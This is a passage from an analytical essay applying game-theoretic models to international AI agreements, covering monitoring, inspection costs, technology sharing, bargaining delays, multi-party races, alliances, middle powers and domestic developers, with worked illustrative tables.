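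U × (1 − R) × P < 1

where U is the value of winning the race safely, R is the catastrophe risk of a race, and P is the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win. With U at 1.5 and R at 10 per cent, a state complies as long as P is below 0.74.

| Value of winning (U) | Catastrophe risk (R) | Compliance pays if P is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
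| 1.5 | Above 33% | Any value |

Faster detection lowers P towards one half, because the other side can respond before the cheater has gained much of a lead.

The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating depends heavily on what happens after a cheater is caught. Suppose a cheater that escapes detection always wins, and one that gets caught has an even chance. At Gan's detection odds, monitoring catches 32 per cent of cheaters in time, so P in this condition is 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84. That is enough monitoring in Gan's game, but in the first row of the table it would have to catch 52 per cent. Getting caught is a lighter punishment in that row because an even race is worth about two thirds as much as compliance, compared with only 40 per cent in Gan's game.

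Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, which makes cheating more tempting. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first row would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. A leader may also refuse to join. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement, it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the deal offers. A modest concession from the laggard would be enough to persuade it to join.

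Chips that prevent violations can make an agreement less stable than chips that only report them, if one side thinks it may find a way around the block. With chips that only report, both sides keep a large amount of usable computing power, so the discovery of one violation could set off a sudden race. But both can respond quickly, which keeps P low. Chips that block forbidden work make cheating harder, but a state that secretly got around the block would advance while its rival's chips still obeyed the rules. If that raised P to 0.9, cheating would be worth 1.2 in the first row of the table.

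Even with this hardware, inspectors would still have to check that factories made the security processors correctly and that nobody was stockpiling chips without them. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in every thousand devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of revealing it. But a thief who wanted to copy a powerful model might need only one compromised device, which a sample of this size would almost certainly miss.

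### When inspection gives away secrets

In Gan's game, monitoring uses resources but has no other drawback. As Gan summarises it, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the transparency that would assure a rival of compliance can also make the inspected state less secure.

Monitoring seems likely to pose a serious security problem in AI. An inspector who examines a training run closely enough to confirm that it is permitted may learn how to reproduce it. A list of data centres helps inspectors verify a cap, but a saboteur could also use it to choose targets.

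Even a moderate loss of security would change Gan's results. Suppose each country loses 0.5 from exposed secrets when it admits inspectors, however often they visit. The gain available to pay for monitoring then falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The deal needs a window of 10.3 months instead of 6.9, and it expires just before month 6. If the loss instead grew with the amount of inspection and equaled the cost of the inspection itself, this would have the same effect as doubling the price of monitoring, and the deal would never begin.

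A leader with better algorithms has more to lose from inspection than a follower does, and one unwilling party is enough to prevent a deal. The follower could compensate the leader, or accept closer inspection of its own sites than of the leader's.

Chips that can prove compliance without revealing the model would be valuable for this reason, even if they saved no money. Each side would first have to believe that the other had not hidden a back door in them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification, and that the device would lock if the processors' results differed. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the casing that protects the comparison.

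### Technology in return for restraint

The leader could make compliance more attractive by sharing some of what it knows. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the laggard gives up the race and the leader shares older discoveries.

Two states do research in each period. A discovery brings immediate benefits and may be the breakthrough that ends the race, though nobody knows in advance how far away the breakthrough is. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

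The leader keeps its word because the laggard can resume racing. Regular cash payments can fail because they don't preserve this ability. While the laggard isn't racing, the gap grows until the laggard could no longer compete, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and would rather race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can collapse before it begins.

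When everyday discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep competing, a deal may be possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win. When the laggard is three behind, the leader sees too little danger to share anything. Both accept a deal only when the gap is two. Higher stakes can help because they make a leader willing to share even with a rival that is some way behind.

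The bargain can also survive poor monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It still complies if the breakthrough is likely to be far off or accidents would be very harmful, because free technology is then worth more than a small chance of winning. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares something at fixed intervals. This arrangement can break down if the leader is unlucky in its research and has nothing new to share.

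Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons, several of them capable of building a bomb within about a decade, objected to a draft that offered them nothing in return for forgoing these weapons. The final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that the United States meant this as a trade. There is evidence that states that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, but joining the treaty seems to make a weapons programme less likely, so the overall effect is hard to judge.

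The same difficulty would be greater in AI, where technology that helps a hospital or a factory may also help a secret research programme. In Gan's model, a follower with stronger research leaves the leader less time to respond. The agreement in Stafford and Trager's model depends on a laggard that could still race, whereas Gan's depends on one that could not catch up quickly. Safety research is the most promising thing to share, because in Gan's model it makes the pause more valuable without helping the follower catch up. In practice, however, some safety methods also make AI systems more capable.

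### A long future and hard bargaining

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience makes promises easier to enforce. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but shows that patience can also make agreements harder to reach.

In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce it. Cooperation produces benefits of 1 a year, of which a party gets a share z. If it cheats, it gains a a year until the other side notices, after a delay of D years. From then on, each loses c a year. With a discount rate of r, a party keeps the deal if

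r × D ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Suppose a is 10, c is 1 and r is 10 per cent a year (figures chosen for illustration). A party with an equal share of the benefits complies if the other side would notice cheating within about 18 months. A party with a fifth of the benefits complies only if detection takes no more than 14 months. A deal that favours the leader therefore needs better monitoring of the laggard. Doubling the discount rate halves both limits.

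Before that, each side can hold out for the deal it prefers. If the two deals give all the benefits to one side or the other, Fearon's formula for the average delay before agreement becomes

1 / [r × (c1 + c2)]

where c1 and c2 are the two sides' yearly losses without a deal. If each loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the average delay is one year. At 5 per cent it is two years. If each loses only 1, the delays are five and ten years. For patient governments, a better deal is worth more and waiting matters less. Fear of an AI race has the opposite effect, because it makes every year without an agreement more costly.

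The long delays depend partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. When both sides know each other's preferences and can propose any compromise, the standard models predict immediate agreement. Delay can still occur when each side is unsure how little the other would accept, as governments negotiating over AI surely would be.

Fearon finds signs of this kind of bargaining in trade talks. In 1967, Kennedy Round negotiators made the decisive concessions only when the American government's authority to sign was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let several such deadlines pass. He also finds that states agree faster on shorter deals because they gain less by holding out. A two-year AI pause should therefore be easier to negotiate than a five-year one, and Gan's results suggest that it would be easier to police. But the parties would have to bargain again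 every two years and would have reason to build up before each round.

States may not bargain seriously if they think nobody could enforce the result. Fearon expects them instead to discuss how monitoring might work, to sign something vague, or not to negotiate. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, for which neither government has described any monitoring, resembles such a vague agreement. Disputes over who gets what may then look like the main obstacle to cooperation only because states never bargain seriously over the issues that are hardest to monitor.

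AI systems that negotiate for governments might be able to make credible promises that governments can't. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) suggests that an AI agent could commit itself to a procedure that others can inspect, such as accepting an equal split unless it can prove that the other agent would settle for less. That might help with the commitment problem, since others can't inspect a government's promise about its future conduct in the same way. But two agents could also lock themselves into incompatible demands, such as 50 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other, and then carry out their threats when talks fail. DiGiovanni's model covers only two agents, assumes that their commitments are fully credible, and leaves out private information. A government would also have to give up the power to overrule its AI delegate, or the delegate's commitment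 would be no more reliable than the government's own.

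## More than two parties

Nearly all models of an AI race or an AI agreement have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the computing infrastructure and talent needed for superintelligence are heavily concentrated. *Capability club*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90 per cent. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world.

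The size of the second player, China, is harder to estimate. Brookings cites an estimate that American private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, but the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Chatham House, a London think tank, put China's AI investment for the same year at $98 billion.

Roussel and colleagues accept that more states may build significant capacity later and expect extra players to leave less room for a moratorium. Extra players increase the effort that goes into a race and let some parties sign a deal without the others.

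### Effort grows with the number of parties

Skaperdas's division rule, in which relative effort decides a fraction g of the prize T, extends easily to n equal parties. Each party then spends gT(n − 1)/n², so total effort is gT(n − 1)/n. With a prize of 100 and g = 0.6, the two-party result from earlier becomes the first row of a longer table (all worked figures in this section are illustrations, not estimates):

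| Number of parties | Effort of each | Total effort | Gain of each | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 48 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 54 | 4.6 | 46 |

Each party puts in less effort as the number of parties grows, but their total effort rises, with the largest increase when a third party joins. In a race where every project carries its own risk of an accident, total effort matters, so ten parties are more dangerous than two. If only the most advanced project is dangerous, ten small projects could be safer.

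A race with more parties is also less predictable. Effort settles at a stable level only if decisiveness is at most 2 with two parties, 1.5 with three, and about 1.1 with ten.

### When two sign and the third does not

In a two-party negotiation, either party's refusal ends the talks, so each has one disagreement payoff. When there are three parties, the payoff from refusing depends on what the other two do next. Suppose three equal parties compete for a prize worth 100 and effort alone decides the outcome (g = 1). Two of them can agree to cap their effort at 10 each, while the third remains free to choose its effort in response.

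| Who accepts a cap of 10 | Third party's effort | Total effort | Gain of each of the first two | Third party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Two parties | 24.7 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 30.6 |
| All three | 10 | 30 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The partial deal cuts total effort by a third, because the outsider increases its own effort only slightly, and it leaves the two signatories a little better off. But most of the benefit goes to the outsider, which prefers the 30.6 it gets by staying out to the 23.3 it would get by joining. If its refusal ended the whole deal, it would get only 11.1.

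If the signatories cap their effort below about 5.6 each while the third party stays out, they end up worse off than with no deal.

### What would make the outsider join

Fear of catastrophe can shrink an outsider's advantage from staying out of an agreement, but it never makes staying out a disadvantage, because the outsider can always copy the cap without signing. Suppose every unit of effort adds half a percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. The outsider's advantage then falls from 7.2 to 2.1. If each party would also lose a further 100 in a catastrophe, the advantage falls to 0.2. Fear makes the outsider more careful but gives it no more reason to accept an obligation. To bring it in, the others must make their own conduct depend on its signature or offer it something that outsiders don't get.

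Two of the parties could state that the pact takes effect only if all three sign. If the third party believed them, it would join, because it would get 23.3 with the pact and 11.1 without it. But it may not believe them, because the other two would get 12.4 by going ahead on their own and only 11.1 by giving up.

A more believable threat is to loosen the cap. If one party stays out, the two signatories do best with caps of 12.5 each, and the outsider gets 25. Under a full agreement with a cap of 5, each of the three members gets 28.3, so the third party joins. In this example an ambitious treaty attracts more members than a modest one, because members save more and anyone who leaves knows that the others will resume part of their effort.

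A treaty limiting what parties spend on the contest holds only in small groups. Under the strictest version, where nobody spends anything, each of n members gets 100/n. A party that leaves gets 25 however many remain, provided the rest then choose the joint effort that is best for them. Three members would therefore stay, since each gets 33.3, but with five members each would get only 20 and one would leave.

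The economist Scott Barrett found a similar pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, such a treaty can have many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation at all.

Payments can help bring in the last holdout. If the third party joins under a cap of 10, the other two gain 11 each, and their combined gain of 22 is more than enough to cover the 7.2 that the third party loses by joining. But every party would like to be the last to sign. If all three demand 30.6 each, their demands total almost 92, while the full agreement is worth only 70.

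Penalties on outsiders may be cheaper. Suppose the signatories control the supply of chips and make effort more expensive for anyone outside the pact. Raising the outsider's costs by about a third is enough to make it join. If its costs doubled, it would get only 13.5 by staying out, while each signatory would get 21.6, compared with 12.4 without the penalty. The signatories therefore gain from carrying out the threat, apart from any lost chip sales. But if they can raise the outsider's costs to more than about 2.2 times their own, they do better by keeping it out than by letting it in.

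The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals combined penalties and payments. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Barrett largely credited the trade restrictions for the treaty's nearly universal membership. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to chips or leading models, though chips also strengthen whoever receives them.

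### Why alliances can fail after they win

Some proposals call for a coalition of democracies to win the AI race together. This would be an alliance, in which members pool their spending to beat a rival, rather than a treaty that limits what they spend. The economics of conflict gives reasons to doubt that such a coalition would last.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyse a contest in two stages. Groups first compete for a prize, and the members of the winning group then compete with each other over how to divide it. Their formulas give the following results for three equal parties and a prize of 100, when two of them form an alliance:

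| | Effort of each ally in the first stage | Chance that the alliance wins | Gain of each ally | Gain of the third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | – | – | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Allies fight over the prize afterwards | 2 | 20% | 3 | 64 |
| Allies can commit to an equal split | 5.6 | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |

In the second row, each ally knows that half of any prize would be lost in the fight between them, so victory is worth only 25 to each. Each also hopes the other will put in most of the effort. In the third row, the allies avoid the fight over the prize but still leave the effort to each other, and they do no better than they would separately. Three parties therefore form no stable alliance unless allies fight more effectively together, for example because their combined research is worth more than their separate research.

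Four parties can do better by forming two equal blocs, where each party gets 9.4, compared with 6.3 if all four stand alone. A party that left its pair would get 25 if the other pair stayed together, but that pair would then win nothing and would gain by splitting up, leaving everyone with 6.3. Parties that foresee this stay in their pairs. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that stable groups in such models usually have to be roughly equal in size.

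Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2006), whose model Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss, predict that all parties will join a single group, provided that members commit in advance to sharing the prize equally. Without that commitment, the members of a universal group would still compete for the prize among themselves. An AI treaty would have this weakness if every state signed it but left the division of benefits for later.

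In *Brothers in Arms* (2013), a laboratory study of alliances by Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath, allies contributed more against a common enemy than the theory predicts, but their solidarity faded quickly once the enemy was gone. The wartime alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union broke down in much the same way after 1945.

That history bears on an argument in *The Coalition* (2025), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares its proposed halt to superintelligence with a defensive military coalition. Former enemies have often formed such coalitions against an urgent shared threat. Here the threat is a technology that the members themselves could build. It remains a threat while they hold back, so it should keep the coalition together for longer than a war would. The coalition would be harder to maintain if safety research succeeded.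 Once the members believed they could control superintelligence, they would no longer share a threat and would still have a reason to fight over the technology.

### A deal between two powers with others outside

A weaker third party is closer to the position of most countries in AI. Suppose each unit of effort costs it twice as much as it costs the leaders. In an unrestricted race, the leaders each put in 25 units of effort, and the third party stays out because it would gain nothing by competing. If the leaders cap their effort at 10 each, the third party enters with 11.6 and has a 37 per cent chance of winning. Each leader's expected payoff is then 21.6, less than the 25 it had in the unrestricted race.

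A two-power deal can therefore create the competitor that ruins it. How far the leaders can cut depends on how far behind the outsiders are:

| Outsider's cost per unit of effort, compared with the leaders' | Lowest cap that keeps it out | Gain of each leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25 (no restraint at all) | 25 |
| 3 times | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 times | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 times | 5 | 45 |

Export controls on outsiders move the leaders down this table, while open-weight models move them up. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so an outsider can start from a capable system instead of building one.

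The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones is a rough measure of how soon outsiders matter. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so the gap between American and Chinese models roughly indicates this lag. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. President Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

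If the two powers stopped advancing for the five years that Finke recommends, outsiders that began seven months behind would catch up unless they advanced at less than 12 per cent of the leaders' old pace. If they began 18 months behind, they could advance at up to 30 per cent of that pace without overtaking the leaders. Outsiders would slow down anyway without new models to learn from, and a deal could stop its members from publishing weights.

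The open-weight lag is a better guide to when outsiders can use a capability than to when they can surpass it. Someone who downloads a model gets nearly all its capabilities, including harmful ones, but needs large amounts of computing power to train a better one. Members of a pact to keep dangerous tools away from criminals therefore have to plan for the lag from the first day. Members of a pact to prevent superintelligence have more time, as long as they can see large data centres being built elsewhere.

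International law allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change in circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks one likely change of this kind would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He also expects the members to press other states to sign, because the dangers threaten everyone.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

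*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others deploy their models, through its market, regional standing or regulation. Some of these countries also supply what frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and the Gulf states have energy and sites for data centres.

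A supplier that takes sides gains most from the side that benefits more from its cooperation. In the earlier example of export controls, doubling B's costs raised A's gain by 11.7 and lowered B's by 8.3, so A could outbid B for the supplier's cooperation. This may help explain why Washington has found partners. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. In VOA's paraphrase, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field.

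Suppliers could instead treat both sides alike. If they doubled the price of chips for both A and B in Skaperdas's model with g = 0.6, each side would buy half as much effort, 7.5 instead of 15, and spend the same amount. The split and each side's gain would not change, and the suppliers would collect the same revenue from half as many chips. If the danger depends on the amount of computing power, the reduction would make everyone safer.

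This result is too optimistic to apply directly to the real world. It leaves out customers who want AI for ordinary purposes and would also have to pay double. China could turn to its own chips. The United States could punish suppliers one at a time, with tariffs or by withdrawing military protection, which would tempt each to make a separate deal. A more ambitious plan, in which middle powers jointly deter every state from building superintelligence, is vulnerable to the same pressure.

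Middle powers also want access to the leaders' frontier technology, and according to Chatham House, their anxiety about getting it has reduced their appetite for strict rules. ECFR recommends making guaranteed access the first priority, and proposes that the EU and countries such as Canada, India and Japan pool the cost of developing their own frontier models. If this group succeeded, it would become a third competitor, which would raise total effort from 30 to 40 in the first table of this section. Its members would have a stronger claim to a seat at the talks, but they would also have intensified the race they wanted to moderate.

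Brookings doubts that middle powers could compete on those terms. Five American companies alone expected capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026, which they could not approach even as a coalition. Brookings advises them to concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and control matter more than cost. That would give them influence over how others use AI, but little over how quickly the leaders develop it.

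A second group has formed around rules. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this call and the American supply-chain declaration, so they have not had to choose between the two approaches.

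### Developers are not their governments

The two-player models treat a country's developers as part of the state. Suppose instead that each country has two developers and all four compete with one another. With T = 100 and g = 0.6, total effort rises from 30 to 45. If each country's developers split its share of the 40 that strength does not decide, each country ends up with 27.5 instead of 35.

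Each government might then think of merging its developers into a national project. The results for A, however, depend on what B does:

| | B keeps two developers | B merges them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps two developers | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| A merges them | 26.7 | 35 |

A wants to merge only if B does, because a single project spends less than two rival projects combined and so wins a smaller share of the contest. This is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, but over industrial policy. The model leaves out any savings from combining two research teams, which could make merging worthwhile for A even if B does not merge.

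Developers may also judge risk differently from their governments. A company can lose at most what it owns, so it has less reason than a state responsible for its people to fear a disaster that would kill millions. But a state may value military superiority that earns the company nothing, in which case the government could want to develop AI faster than its own developers do.

Chatham House expects companies to resist an agreement's transparency requirements, verification and capability limits, especially while competition rewards secrecy and speed. But a developer with a clear lead could welcome a capability cap that keeps it ahead, while its nearest domestic competitor would fight the same cap. A government negotiating abroad has to settle that dispute at home, where elections would influence its decision. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year American presidential cycle as a reason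 short-term interests may override a state's long-term ones.

Governments also depend on developers for information. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week, according to Chatham House. A state that can't check what its own companies are doing can't credibly promise another state that those companies will comply. Foreign inspectors would then be useful to both governments, because they would also tell each one what was happening in its own industry.

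### Starting with two or starting wide

Two parties can reach a deal more easily than twenty. If each party independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a text, two would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, and twenty would all accept it 12 per cent of the time. Real decisions are not independent, but each additional party is another that could hold out. Chatham House warns that the UN's need for consensus tends to produce agreements at the lowest common denominator. Since the United States and China have most of the computing power, a cap that binds only them would cover most of the AI development effort.

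The strongest argument against starting with a two-party agreement is that the United States and China may not want one. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present". It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Lasting rules may therefore emerge only after a crisis has made inaction worse than coordination.

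The leaders' statements since September mostly support Chatham House's claim. After the Washington summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open itself up to others, CBS News reported. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The new US-China dialogue shows that the two countries will talk about accidents, but this doesn't contradict Chatham House's claim, which is about enforceable agreements.

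Starting with a wide group of countries avoids waiting for the United States and China. The group could establish common tests, reporting rules and perhaps a body of inspectors, which would be in place when the two powers want them. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes that both will eventually join the September call, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). But the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown. The call is also not binding, and Britain, France, the United States and China have not joined it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). This is the trade-off in Barrett's model, in which a treaty can have many members as long as it requires little of them.

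Britain's absence may be temporary. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead efforts towards a global agreement. It also notes that AI will be central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

In the models, an order of joining between the two extremes works better than either. The two powers would begin with a moderate cap, because a strict one would draw outsiders into the competition, and lower it as others joined. They would first approach the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, because a handful of suppliers could raise outsiders' costs. In the table of those costs, raising them from twice to four times the leaders' own is worth 12.5 to each leader. A country with no computing power and no part in the supply chain would add legitimacy but hardly change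 how much the leaders can safely give up.

China would probably insist on some of these additions itself. A deal that bound the United States but not Britain or Japan could leave American companies free to continue their work in an allied country. Finke's hypothetical agreement avoids this by including all NATO members and China, though it leaves out Japan and South Korea. The suppliers would know that the cap couldn't fall any further without them, and could ask for access to the leaders' best models in return for joining.
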